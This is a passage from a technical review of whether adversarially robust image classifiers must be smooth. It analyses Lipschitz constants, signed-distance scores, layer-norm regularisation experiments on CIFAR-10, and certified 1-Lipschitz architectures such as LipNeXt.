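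The proof is correct, but the steep part lies outside the range of valid pixel values. A pixel value of 3, for example, would be three times as bright as white. The label also needn't change between the two boxes, because the labels start at 1 and outputs near −1 and 0 both round to label 1. Someone who believes that robust networks must be smooth could accept Proposition 2 and reply that only inputs with valid pixel values matter.

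That reply fails too, because the boxes can be moved to valid pixel values. Liang and Huang don't do this, but it needs only a small change to their proof. The inputs with valid pixel values form a solid cube, which can't be split into two or more separate closed pieces. The attacked pictures of the different classes form separate closed pieces, so they can't fill the cube. Two tiny boxes fit into the space left over, and the rest of the proof is the same. The network is then extremely steep at valid pixel values, but still only at inputs that no attack within the radius could produce from a real picture.

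### Steepness between the classes

A network's output has to change somewhere between one class and the next, so this is a more natural place for it to be steep. A toy classifier, constructed here for illustration and not found in the papers, shows the effect. One class is at 0, the other is at 1, and the decision is the sign of

$$f(x)=\mathrm{clip}\big(k(x-0.5),\,-1,\,1\big),$$

where clip replaces anything below −1 with −1 and anything above 1 with 1. The one-number classifier that illustrated the difference between global and local certificates was the case k = 100. Two ReLU neurons are enough to compute f. The decision changes at x = 0.5 for every positive k, so the distance from x = 0 to the boundary is always 0.5.

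| k | Global Lipschitz constant | Local constant within 0.4 of x = 0 | True distance to the boundary | Certified distance, global | Certified distance, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.4995 |

Raising k from 2 to 2,000 shrinks the global certificate by a factor of a thousand but doesn't change the classifier's decisions. It also makes the score flatter near the two classes. With k = 2, the score rises all the way from 0 to 1, while with k = 2,000 it is constant except within 0.0005 of the boundary, so the local certificate covers nearly the whole distance to the boundary. The larger global constant here comes with smaller local constants around the data, which is the opposite of what the argument against large norms assumes.

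*Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* argues on similar grounds that a global Lipschitz constant may not be meaningful for classifiers. The paper considers a network that outputs 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. If two pictures of different classes are at distance d, the outputs must change by 1 over that distance, so the constant is at least 1/d. The two closest CIFAR-10 training pictures of different classes are 0.212 apart in ℓ∞, so the constant must be at least 4.7. This agrees with the paper's remark that limiting the constant to a value below about 4 can prevent the training error from reaching zero.

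The paper also recommends that robust networks avoid sharp transitions near the boundary. That may be sensible advice for training, particularly if unseen pictures fall between the known ones, but robustness doesn't require it. In the toy classifier, a sharper transition doesn't bring the boundary closer to the data.

### Steepness around every picture

Liang and Huang conclude from Proposition 2 that the local Lipschitz constant is what matters, and they call local smoothness "already sufficient" for robustness. But local smoothness is sufficient only if the score margin is large enough for the certificate to cover the attack radius.

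Local smoothness isn't necessary either. Another example constructed for illustration uses their rule that the decision is the label nearest to the output. Consider the score

$$g(x)=1+0.3\sin(\omega x).$$

The function always lies between 0.7 and 1.3, so it rounds to label 1 for every x, and no change to the input can alter the label. But its slope reaches 0.3ω. If ω is ten million, the slope reaches three million within every interval a millionth long, so the local Lipschitz constant is very large around every input.

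A classifier with only one label is trivial, but we can add the same ripple to the function h in the proof of Theorem 2. Replace h(x) with h(x) + 0.3 sin(ωx₁), where x₁ is the first of a picture's 3,072 numbers. The new function is still continuous on K, so some network F approximates it to within 0.1 on K. For any attacked picture of class c, the output of F is then within 0.4 of c, so it rounds to the correct label and F has a robust accuracy of 1.

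Now compare a peak of the sine wave with the next trough, while the other 3,071 numbers stay the same. The output of F is at least c + 0.2 at the peak and at most c − 0.2 at the trough, and the two inputs are only π/ω apart. The Lipschitz constant is therefore at least

$$\frac{0.4}{\pi/\omega}\;=\;\frac{0.4\,\omega}{\pi}.$$

With ω equal to eight million, this is slightly more than a million. An attacker who can change x₁ by 8/255 in either direction can move across tens of thousands of peaks and troughs, so the bound holds in the neighbourhood of every picture. This strengthens Proposition 2, because even the local Lipschitz constants of a perfectly robust network can be arbitrarily large. The output changes sharply near every picture, but the prediction stays the same because the output never gets halfway to another label.

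Such a network would be robust, but this would be very hard to show. A Lipschitz certificate, global or local, would guarantee safety only for changes smaller than a millionth, although every picture is safe up to 8/255. Gradient attacks would also be uninformative, because the gradient at a picture would mostly reflect the nearest ripple rather than the direction of another class. The same ripples on a fragile network could cause PGD to miss its weaknesses.

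We have no reason to expect training to produce a network like this. TRADES, for example, would penalise such ripples even though they don't change any label. The ripple shows that robustness doesn't logically require local smoothness, but it doesn't show how common such networks are.

### Why a small constant proves nothing by itself

A small Lipschitz constant doesn't make a classifier robust, because rescaling the scores changes the constant but not the decisions. Béthune and colleagues point out that any conventional network has a finite Lipschitz constant L, even if its value is unknown. Dividing the network's scores by L gives a network with a constant of at most 1 and the same clean and robust accuracy. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench would still have zero robust accuracy after this division.

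Von Berg, Fono and colleagues make the same argument in *The Price of Robustness* (2026) and credit it to Liu and Hansen. They conclude that the Lipschitz constant of a score function is uninformative on its own, because it need not reflect the shape of the decision boundary. Measuring the constant of the decision instead doesn't help. The decision jumps from one label to another, so its constant is infinite unless the classifier gives every input the same label.

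Rescaling also gives a much shorter proof of Proposition 2 for classifiers that pick the highest score. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by a million in a perfectly robust network changes no decisions, but makes the global and local Lipschitz constants a million times larger. This doesn't work under Liang and Huang's nearest-label rule, because it would turn an output of 2 into two million. Their proof therefore needs the two boxes, and it shows that large constants don't come only from scaling the output.

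The certified distance is the ratio of the score's size to the Lipschitz constant, so it avoids the problem of scale. But it still depends on the choice of score function, as von Berg and colleagues point out. In the toy classifier, the ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.0005 as k grows from 2 to 2,000, even though no decision changes. A low ratio can therefore mean that the classifier is fragile, or only that its score function is unnecessarily steep.

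### A smooth score with the same decisions

For two classes, there is always a score function for which the ratio equals the true distance to the boundary. It is called the signed distance. For an input with a positive label, it is the distance to the nearest input with a negative label. For an input with a negative label, it is minus the distance to the nearest input with a positive label:

$$d(x)=\begin{cases}\;\;\,\mathrm{dist}(x,\text{negative region}) & \text{if } x \text{ has the positive label},\\ -\,\mathrm{dist}(x,\text{positive region}) & \text{if } x \text{ has the negative label}.\end{cases}$$

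In the toy classifier, the signed distance is x − 0.5 for every k.

Von Berg and colleagues prove that the signed distance has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. For two inputs x and y with the same label, this follows from the triangle inequality, because moving from x to y changes the distance to the other region by at most ‖x − y‖.

Suppose instead that x is positive and y is negative. Go from x to y in a straight line, and let w be the point where the label first stops being positive. There are inputs of both labels at w or arbitrarily close to it. The distance from x to the negative region is therefore at most ‖x − w‖, and the distance from y to the positive region is at most ‖w − y‖. Since d(x) is positive or zero and d(y) is negative or zero, the difference between them is the sum of these two distances:

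$$|d(x)-d(y)|\;\le\;\|x-w\|+\|w-y\|\;=\;\|x-y\|.$$

The argument works in any norm, as long as the straight line between the two inputs stays inside the space of possible inputs. Von Berg and colleagues state the result for any space in which a path connects any two points, which is too general. In a horseshoe-shaped space, the tips could be 0.1 apart and have opposite labels, with scores of 0.1 and −0.1. The scores would then differ by 0.2, twice the distance between the tips. This doesn't affect pictures, because the cube of valid pixel values contains the straight line between any two of its points.

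The signed distance must also give the same decisions as the original classifier. Away from the boundary, its sign is correct by definition. On the boundary the score is zero, so the decisions match if zero counts as positive and the original classifier labels every boundary input positive. This condition is very mild, since boundary inputs hardly ever occur in practice.

The certificate is exact when the score is the signed distance d(x). The score's Lipschitz constant is at most 1, so the certified distance is at least |d(x)|, the true distance to the boundary. Béthune and colleagues note that an attacker could reach the boundary in a single step, because the gradient lies along the shortest route to it. They see this as a possible advantage because it may make the network easier to interpret. A smooth score can therefore make attacks easier to find without making the classifier less robust.

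### Does smoothness limit what a classifier can decide?

Liang and Huang warn that a small global Lipschitz constant may reduce a network's expressive power and lower its clean accuracy. Their example is the function 1/x between 0.5 and 1, whose slope reaches 4 in size. The function falls from 2 to 1 over this interval, while a function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can fall by at most 0.5. Any such function must therefore have an error of at least 0.25 somewhere in the interval.

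This objection holds when the output has to equal a particular number, but a classifier only has to get the decision right. Suppose the task is to decide whether 1/x is greater than 1.5 for positive x. This is true exactly when x is less than 2/3, so the score 2/3 − x always has the correct sign, and its Lipschitz constant is 1. Béthune and colleagues likewise point out that the constraint limits the slope of the score, not the shape of the decision boundary.

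The nearest-label rule is closer to Liang and Huang's example. It requires an output below 1.5 for a picture with label 1 and above 9.5 for one with label 10. If two such pictures were 0.212 apart, the network would need a Lipschitz constant of at least 8/0.212, or about 38. This bound comes from using consecutive whole numbers as labels. Ordinary classifiers have one score per class and pick the highest, so they can shrink all their scores by the same factor without changing a decision.

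Béthune and colleagues tested what networks can learn when their design keeps the Lipschitz constant at or below 1. One network learned the signed distance to a jagged, almost fractal boundary based on the Koch snowflake. Another reached 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with randomly assigned labels. A network can therefore be smooth by this measure and still memorise labels unrelated to the images.

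Smooth networks can also be perfectly robust when the classes are separated. Béthune and colleagues prove that if two classes are separated, some network with a constant of at most 1 classifies them without error. A small extension of the idea gives robustness as well. Let P be the positive class and N the negative class, at least D apart in the ℓ2 norm, and consider the score

$$s(x)=\tfrac12\big[\mathrm{dist}(x,N)-\mathrm{dist}(x,P)\big].$$

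Each distance has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and so does half their difference. The score s is at least D/2 on every positive picture and at most −D/2 on every negative one. A network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 can approximate s as closely as one likes, by the approximation theorem that Béthune and colleagues use.

Suppose the classes are 1.2 apart and the attack radius is 0.5. The score s then has an absolute value of at least 0.6 on every picture. A network within 0.05 of s has scores with the correct sign and an absolute value of at least 0.55, so its certificate covers every picture up to a distance of 0.55, which exceeds the attack radius. This network is accurate, robust and smooth, and its robustness is easy to prove. Under the same assumption of separated classes, Proposition 2 gives equally robust networks with arbitrarily large Lipschitz constants, so a robust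 network can be smooth but does not have to be.

None of this gives a practical way to find the smooth score. Calculating the signed distance at a picture means finding the smallest change that alters its label, which is the problem a perfect attack would solve. Von Berg and colleagues note that computing such distances for neural networks is NP-hard. Computing the score s requires the distance to every picture that either class could contain, as did the rule in Yang and colleagues' existence proof.

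### What remains true of the belief in smoothness

The signed distance leads to an exact version of the common belief. If the correct label y is +1 or −1, then, ignoring inputs whose distance to the boundary is exactly ε,

$$\text{robust accuracy}\;=\;\Pr\big[\,y\,d(x)>\varepsilon\,\big].$$

Every two-class classifier that meets the mild conditions, however fragile, has such a score. The score's Lipschitz constant is always at most 1, so it can't be used to tell robust classifiers from fragile ones. They differ in the size of their scores, which exceed ε on most pictures for a robust classifier and are tiny for a fragile one.

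A robust classifier is therefore always smooth in the sense that some smooth score, with large values on the pictures, would give the same decisions. But the score its network computes can be arbitrarily steep. The claim that a robust network "need not be smooth" is true of this computed score, but it doesn't mean that robustness is incompatible with smoothness, or that making a network steeper would make it more robust. The existence of a smooth score also doesn't guarantee that a network of practical size can compute it.

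The propositions also have limited consequences for training. Liang and Huang suggest in their abstract that enforcing small layer norms "may be neither necessary nor effective" for robustness. Proposition 2 supports the claim that it may be unnecessary, because it shows that robust networks with large Lipschitz constants exist, and a ReLU network with a large constant must have at least one large layer norm. The proposition can't support the claim that it may be ineffective, because an existence proof doesn't show which networks training finds or whether penalizing the norms would lead to better ones. Liang and Huang rely on experiments with trained networks for that claim.

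Smoothness also remains useful for proving robustness. A network with a large Lipschitz constant may resist every attack within the radius, but that constant can't be used to prove it, so its developers would need another kind of certificate, which usually takes more computation.

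## Are trained robust networks smoother than ordinary ones?

Adversarially trained networks are much smoother than ordinary ones near real images. One estimate of the local Lipschitz constant on CIFAR-10 is sixteen times smaller after adversarial training. But these networks don't look smoother when measured by the norms of their layers, which adversarial training leaves about the same or makes larger. Shrinking the norms during ordinary training has also done little for robustness.

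### Shrinking the layer norms

In their first experiment, Liang and Huang trained four fairly small networks (VGG-11, ResNet-18, SENet-18 and RegNetX-200MF) on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. They compared plain versions with versions whose layer norms they kept small by one of three methods.

Weight decay, the most common, penalises large weights in general. Singular value clipping finds the directions in which a layer stretches its input by more than a chosen limit, and reduces the stretching to that limit. The third method, norm decay, is Liang and Huang's own. It adds the average layer norm to the training loss:

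$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal L(\theta)+\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|\theta^{(i)}\|_p .$$

Here N is the number of layers, θ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the linear map of layer i, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The norm is either ℓ1 or ℓ∞.

A convolutional layer computes each output channel as a weighted sum over a small patch of its input, using the same weights at every position. The layer's ℓ∞ norm is the largest total of absolute weights in any one channel. If one channel has the weights 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2 and another has 0.4, 0.4 and −0.1, the totals are 1.0 and 0.9, so the norm is 1.0. The ℓ∞ version of norm decay then pushes the first channel's three weights equally towards zero and leaves the second channel alone. After the update a different channel may have the largest total, so the program averages the push over recent steps to keep training stable.

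Under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 4/255, all the networks trained with these methods had practically zero robust accuracy. Liang and Huang therefore reduced the radius to 1/255. These are some of their results for ResNet-18:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 93.2% | 37.0% |
| ℓ∞ norm decay, β = 0.01 | 93.0% | 20.0% |
| ℓ1 norm decay, β = 0.01 | 92.5% | 24.5% |
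| Weight decay, 0.01 | 94.3% | 28.2% |
| Weight decay, 0.00001 | 92.7% | 40.9% |
| Clipping at 1.5 | 94.2% | 43.2% |
| Clipping at 0.5 | 93.6% | 35.2% |
| Clipping at 0.1 | 91.9% | 44.1% |

The main results cover four architectures and four penalties, counting the two versions of norm decay separately. In all sixteen combinations, the strongest setting gave lower robust accuracy than plain training, though clean accuracy rose in ten of them. Milder settings had mixed effects, except on RegNetX, where no setting matched the plain network's robust accuracy.

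Clipping on ResNet-18 is the main exception. A limit of 1.5 raised both clean and robust accuracy, and the tightest limit, 0.1, gave the highest robust accuracy of all, though that result appears only in the appendix. As the limit fell from 2.0 to 0.1, robust accuracy went from 39.8% to 43.2%, 41.7%, 35.2% and then 44.1%. This irregular pattern suggests that differences of a few points may be chance variation between training runs.

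All these networks are fragile. At the same tiny radius, Hou and Liu's adversarially trained WideResNet had a robust accuracy of 85.66%. The experiment is good evidence that small layer norms don't protect an ordinarily trained network against attacks of the usual size, but much weaker evidence that they harm it.

Liang and Huang suggest that a network with restricted weights may have to give up local smoothness to keep its clean accuracy. That would explain the lower robust accuracy, but it remains a conjecture because the experiment measured layer norms, not the network's slopes near the images.

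### The effect of batch normalisation

Most of these networks also contain batch normalisation layers, which complicate the result. During training, such a layer divides each feature by its spread and then multiplies it by a learned factor. Suppose the weights of the preceding convolutional layer all halve. Its outputs and their spread also halve, so the batch normalisation layer divides by a number half as large and restores the original values. The convolutional layer's norm has halved and the batch normalisation layer's norm has doubled, but the network still computes the same function.

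Liang and Huang noticed that in some runs the norms of the batch normalisation layers grew enormously as the other norms shrank. They repeated the norm-decay experiment with the batch normalisation norms capped at 5. For ResNet-18 with the strongest ℓ∞ penalty in the main results, robust accuracy rose from 20.0% to 27.8%, still well below the plain network's 37.0%. With the ℓ1 penalty at the same strength, training failed and clean accuracy fell to 10.4%, about what guessing would give. They concluded that regularising norms is ineffective, but a cap of 5 is loose, since ten layers of norm 5 could together stretch an input by a factor of almost ten million.

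In *Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Telgarsky and Sundaram (2024) controlled the norms more tightly. Their clipping method is also accurate for layers that skip positions or pad the edges of the picture, where the method Liang and Huang used is only approximate. They clipped the convolutional and fully connected layers of a ResNet-18 to a norm of 1 and handled batch normalisation in several ways.

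| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 50-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Not clipped | 94.77% | 22.15% |
| Clipped, batch normalisation unrestricted | 95.28% | 24.48% |
| Clipped, also jointly with batch normalisation | 94.63% | 25.02% |
| Clipped, batch normalisation limited to 1 | 90.59% | 25.97% |
| Clipped, batch normalisation removed | 92.08% | 41.37% |

Clipping alone gained about two points, and also removing batch normalisation gained another seventeen. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues attribute the small gain from clipping alone to batch normalisation undoing the clipping. When they measured each convolutional layer together with the batch normalisation after it, some pairs had norms far above 1.

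This is a reasonable criticism of Liang and Huang's first experiment, which may not have reduced the steepness of the networks very much. But the fourth row of the table doesn't fit the idea that small norms produced the large gain, because accuracy under attack is only 26% even though the batch normalisation layers also have norms of at most 1. Batch normalisation may reduce robustness in some other way, or limiting it may shrink the score margins along with the slopes. The comparison doesn't include an unclipped network without batch normalisation, which would help to separate these explanations.

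The attack also seems to have been mild. Its stated radius is 0.02, or about 5/255, yet the unclipped network kept 22% accuracy, whereas Hou and Liu's ordinary network kept 25% at 1/255 and 0% at 4/255. So even the 41% is probably not evidence of robustness at the usual radius.

### Layer norms after adversarial training

In their second experiment, Liang and Huang trained the same four architectures to be robust and measured their norms. They used plain adversarial training, TRADES and adversarial logit pairing, which also trains the network to give similar scores to a picture and its attacked copy. The layers of the robust networks had ℓ∞ norms comparable to those of the ordinary networks, or larger. The difference was especially clear for SENet.

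Adversarial training therefore doesn't work by making all the layer norms small. It is less certain that it makes them larger. Liang and Huang trained the robust networks with an initial learning rate of 0.1, ten times the rate in their first experiment, and don't make clear whether they used the same rate for the ordinary networks in the comparison. If they didn't, the difference in learning rate alone could have changed the norms.

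Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023), in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, found a similar pattern in VGG networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They combined the norms of all d layers into a single number, the spectral complexity:

$$\Phi=(s_1 s_2\cdots s_d)^2\left(\frac{F_1^2}{s_1^2}+\frac{F_2^2}{s_2^2}+\cdots+\frac{F_d^2}{s_d^2}\right).$$

Here sᵢ is the ℓ2 norm of layer i, and Fᵢ is the square root of the sum of that layer's squared weights. Adversarial training gave a significantly larger Φ than ordinary training.

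A product over many layers magnifies small changes. If every norm in an eleven-layer network grew by 20%, the first factor would grow about 55 times. Xiao and colleagues use Φ to bound how much worse a network does on new pictures than on its training pictures, and acknowledge that such bounds are far too large in practice. Their bound on CIFAR-10 exceeds a billion, although an error rate can't exceed 1. A larger Φ therefore shows that the norms grew, but very little about how steep the network's output is.

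### Slopes near the pictures

Computing a tight global Lipschitz constant for a deep network is difficult, so much of the research relies on bounds and approximations, as *Does Order Matter* (2026) notes. Yang and colleagues estimated local constants around the test pictures instead, using

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \frac{\|f(x_i)-f(x_i')\|_1}{\|x_i-x_i'\|_\infty}.$$

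The numerator is the total change in the network's scores across all classes. For each test picture, a ten-step search similar to PGD looks for the altered copy with the largest ratio, and the estimate is the average of these ratios over all the pictures. The search may miss the steepest direction, so the true average could be higher. The average can also be low even if the network is very steep in a few places.

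The table gives results for a WideResNet-40-10 on CIFAR-10, with a radius of 0.031 and a ten-step PGD attack. Each row comes from a single training run.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Estimated local constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.81% | 0.00% | 425.71 |
| Locally linear regularisation | 91.44% | 22.05% | 94.68 |
| Gradient regularisation | 80.74% | 21.32% | 28.53 |
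| TRADES, β = 1 | 84.96% | 43.66% | 28.01 |
| Adversarial training | 83.51% | 43.51% | 26.23 |
| Robust self-training, λ = 2 | 83.87% | 41.75% | 23.80 |
| Robust self-training, λ = 1 | 84.61% | 40.89% | 23.15 |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 85.55% | 46.63% | 22.42 |
| Robust self-training, λ = 0.5 | 85.11% | 39.58% | 20.67 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.46% | 48.58% | 13.05 |

Gradient regularisation penalises the slope of the loss at each training picture. Locally linear regularisation penalises both the curvature of the loss within the attack radius and part of its slope. In robust self-training, λ is the weight on the attacked pictures.

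The ordinary network is by far the steepest and the least robust, and the smoothest network is the most robust. Yang and colleagues conclude that locally smoother networks mostly have higher robust accuracy, with diminishing returns. They reached the same conclusion with a second, stronger attack, which lowered most of the figures by a few points.

Smoothness and robustness are less closely related than the extremes suggest. Gradient regularisation made the network about as smooth as adversarial training did, but gave it only half the robust accuracy. For robust self-training, a larger λ went with a *larger* Lipschitz constant and higher robust accuracy. The rank correlation between smoothness and robust accuracy is 1 if a smoother network is always more robust and 0 if the two orderings are unrelated. In the table, it is 0.69 for all ten networks but only 0.11 for the seven trained on attacked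 pictures, so most of the correlation comes from the difference between those seven and the other three.

The other datasets have similar exceptions. On Restricted ImageNet, the constant fell from 32,229 with ordinary training to 288 with adversarial training, and robust accuracy rose from 7.89% to 82.25%. But TRADES with β = 1 had a larger constant than gradient regularisation (2,145 against 887) and higher robust accuracy (79.90% against 62.14%). On MNIST, the smoothest version of the smaller network had a constant of 2.87 and 93.68% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gave a constant of 8.84 and 97.21% robust accuracy.

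### How large norms and gentle slopes can coexist

Liang and Huang measured the most that each layer could stretch its input (the layer's norm), while Yang and colleagues measured how steeply the whole network's output changed near the test images. The product of the layer norms would equal the network's steepness only if each layer's output pointed in exactly the direction that the next layer stretches most.

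Random networks show how far apart the two quantities can be. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, studied networks with random weights, as they are before training. If the network is wide enough and its layers add no constants, its ℓ2 Lipschitz constant grows with the number of hidden layers L only in proportion to

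$$\sqrt{\ln(eL)},$$

up to a constant factor. By a standard result on random matrices, each extra hidden layer has an ℓ2 norm of about 2.83. Going from one hidden layer to eleven therefore multiplies the product of the norms by 2.83¹⁰, or about 33,000, while the formula grows by a factor of only 1.8. Dirksen and colleagues leave ReLU networks after training to future work, so there is no equally exact result for the networks that matter here.

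Large weights can even make a network flatter near the data, as in the toy classifier clip(k(x − 0.5), −1, 1), with one class at 0 and the other at 1. Written as a network, it is

$$f(x)=-1+\mathrm{ReLU}\big(k(x-0.5)+1\big)-\mathrm{ReLU}\big(k(x-0.5)-1\big).$$

If k is greater than 2, both neurons output zero near x = 0. Near x = 1 both are active, but the second layer subtracts one from the other, so their contributions to the slope, k and −k, cancel. Raising k therefore increases the norm of the first layer without making the output steeper near either class.

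Robust image networks may do something similar, but these measurements can't confirm it because Yang and colleagues estimated slopes for a much larger network than any of Liang and Huang's four.

### The scale of the scores

Yang and colleagues applied their formula to the raw scores, so their estimates depend on the scale of the scores, which can vary with the training method. Once an ordinary network labels every training picture correctly, as this one did, it can reduce its loss further just by making all its scores larger. This helps less in adversarial training, because larger scores also increase the loss on attacked pictures that the network still gets wrong. Some of the sixteen-fold difference between 425.71 and 26.23 may therefore come from scale.

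Multiplying each constant by the attack radius of 0.031 gives a limit on the total change in the scores. If we treat the average constant as exact and apply it to every picture, this limit is about 13.2 for the ordinary network, 0.88 for gradient regularisation, 0.81 for adversarial training and 0.40 for TRADES with β = 6. To succeed, an attack must close the score margin, and it can't close a margin larger than the limit. With adversarial training, a picture would therefore be safe if its margin were larger than 0.81.

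Whether 0.81 is a small change depends on the margins. An attacker can change the scores by about the same amount after gradient regularisation as after adversarial training, but fools the gradient-regularised network on many more pictures. Smaller margins under gradient regularisation would explain this. Dividing each picture's constant by its margin would remove the effect of scale from the comparison.

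The correlation between robustness and smoothness is real, but it mainly shows that training on attacked pictures tends to produce both robust decisions and scores that change little. It can't show that the smaller slopes caused the robustness. TRADES, for instance, penalises changes in the network's output, so it would lower the Lipschitz estimate even if smoothness wasn't why the network resisted attacks.

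### Measurements from 2024 to 2026

*Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a stricter estimate of the Lipschitz constant, which takes the largest ratio found in ten runs instead of an average over pictures. Adversarially trained networks again had smaller constants than ordinary ones. The paper's own method had a relatively large constant on CIFAR-100, but the highest accuracy of any method on the altered pictures that produced the largest ratios.

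*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) compared an ordinary network with one trained by Jacobian regularisation. The regularised network had smaller estimated local Lipschitz constants and fewer failures at every neighbourhood size. The smaller constants are unsurprising, since Jacobian regularisation directly penalises the slopes of the scores.

Deliberately changing a network's smoothness gives better evidence about cause and effect than a correlation between separately trained networks. *Data-Driven Lipschitz Continuity* (2024) describes a way to do this without retraining, by compressing the range of numbers entering one layer. The compression uses a single parameter, set by one pass through the training data. This reduces a Lipschitz constant measured only on real data, and the paper reports higher robust accuracy on RobustBench when the method is added to existing defences. But compressing a layer's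 input can also change the network's decisions, so the smaller constant may not be the whole reason for the gain. The paper leaves open why clean accuracy improved too.

*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) compared two simple fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, both with a clean accuracy of about 45%. The upper bound on the Lipschitz constant was 15.2 for one network and 7,618.8 for the other. As the ℓ2 attack radius grew, the network with the smaller upper bound lost accuracy more gradually. Matching the clean accuracy makes this comparison fairer than most, but the networks were also trained with different optimisers, the programs that adjust the weights. Both networks are also much less accurate than those on RobustBench.

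*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) reports the least encouraging results. It varied both the Lipschitz training and the final part of the network, which turns features into a label. With the usual softmax output, which converts scores into probabilities, Lipschitz training brought almost no benefit on datasets other than MNIST. Replacing softmax with a rule that compares the features with learned examples of each class, called prototypes, had a clearer effect. On CIFAR-10, the average change one attack needed to fool the prototype network was 0.194 both with and without Lipschitz training.

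## What does a smoothness constraint buy, and what does it cost?

Limiting a network's Lipschitz constant may do little to make it robust, but it greatly reduces the computation needed to prove robustness. One of the strongest networks built this way labels 92.7% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. For 55.8% of the test images, its label is correct and provably unchanged by any perturbation with ℓ2 norm up to 0.42. Adversarially trained networks seem to be robust on more images, but without proof. Certified results on ImageNet are still weak.

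### A certificate from a single pass

Suppose a network has one score per class and a Lipschitz constant of L in the ℓ2 norm. An input change of length δ can then move the list of scores by a distance of at most Lδ. An attacker wants the winning score to fall and the runner-up's to rise. The most effective way to use that distance is to split it equally, so that each score changes by Lδ/√2. The margin therefore shrinks by at most √2Lδ, and Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the certified radius as

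$$r(x)=\frac{F_y(x)-\max_{j\neq y}F_j(x)}{\sqrt2\,L},$$

where F_y is the winning score. A network with L = 1 needs a margin of 0.6 to certify a radius of 0.42. In the ℓ∞ norm, the denominator is 2L. *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems* uses 2L for the ℓ2 norm as well, which is valid but makes every certified radius 29% smaller than it needs to be.

The network already computes the scores to classify the picture, so if its developers know L, the certificate takes only an extra subtraction and division. By contrast, checking an ordinary ReLU network exactly is NP-complete, and Brau and colleagues consider it too slow for real-time use on networks of interesting size.

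They also compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but moving the image an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07 reduced the margin to zero. A 1-Lipschitz network (one with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1) had a margin of only 0.34 on the same image, which gives a certified radius of about 0.24. The ordinary network's margin was thirty times larger, but the distance to its decision boundary was less than a third of the other network's certified radius.

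### How to build a 1-Lipschitz network

If no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, the whole network can't either. The simplest way to ensure this is to divide each layer's weight matrix by its norm. But suppose a layer doubles lengths in one direction and halves them in another. After the division, it preserves lengths in the first direction and shrinks them to a quarter in the second. Five such layers in a row would shrink the second direction by a factor of 1,024, so the scores would hardly change when the input moved that way. The network would be smooth, but its margins might be too small to certify anything useful.

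Many designs therefore use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input and preserve every length. Ordinary training would soon make such a matrix non-orthogonal. Parseval networks, an early design, add a penalty that pulls the matrix back towards orthogonality, but this doesn't guarantee an exact limit. A stricter method trains a matrix θ of unrestricted numbers and computes the layer's weights from it, for example as exp(θ − θᵀ), where θᵀ is θ with its rows and columns swapped. The result is always orthogonal. In two dimensions, if the only nonzero entry of θ is t in the top right corner, the weights are

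$$\exp\begin{pmatrix}0&t\\-t&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\cos t&\sin t\\-\sin t&\cos t\end{pmatrix},$$

which is a rotation for every t. Training can change t freely without ever breaking the limit.

The activation function matters too. ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, but it turns both (−1, 3) and (−2, 3) into (0, 3), so the difference between them disappears. GroupSort, a common replacement, sorts small groups of numbers, so the same pairs become (3, −1) and (3, −2), which are still 1 apart.

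Convolutions are harder to constrain. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, prove that if a convolution handles each channel separately, wraps around at the edges and preserves all distances, it can have only one nonzero weight, which must be 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the picture and possibly reverse its sign. This rules out even a simple blur, which can make a fine checkerboard and a plain grey square look the same.

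Their network, LipNeXt, therefore has no learned convolutions. Each block rotates the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts a quarter of them by one position, mixes them again, and takes the absolute value of three quarters of the results. Removing the shifts, which let the network compare neighbouring positions, lowered its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%. Hu and colleagues update each orthogonal matrix by multiplying it by a small rotation at every training step, rather than recomputing it from unconstrained parameters. This made it practical to train networks with up to two billion weights.

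Attention, the central operation of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. Researchers have designed Lipschitz substitutes for it, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The table gives Hu and colleagues' figures for clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and for the share of test images that each network labels correctly with a certificate at ℓ2 radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 (about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42). AOL and BRONet are earlier designs with different kinds of constrained layers.

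| Network | Weights | Added images | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL, 2022 | 136 million | none | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet, 2025 | 68 million | none | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 64 million | none | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 256 million | none | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
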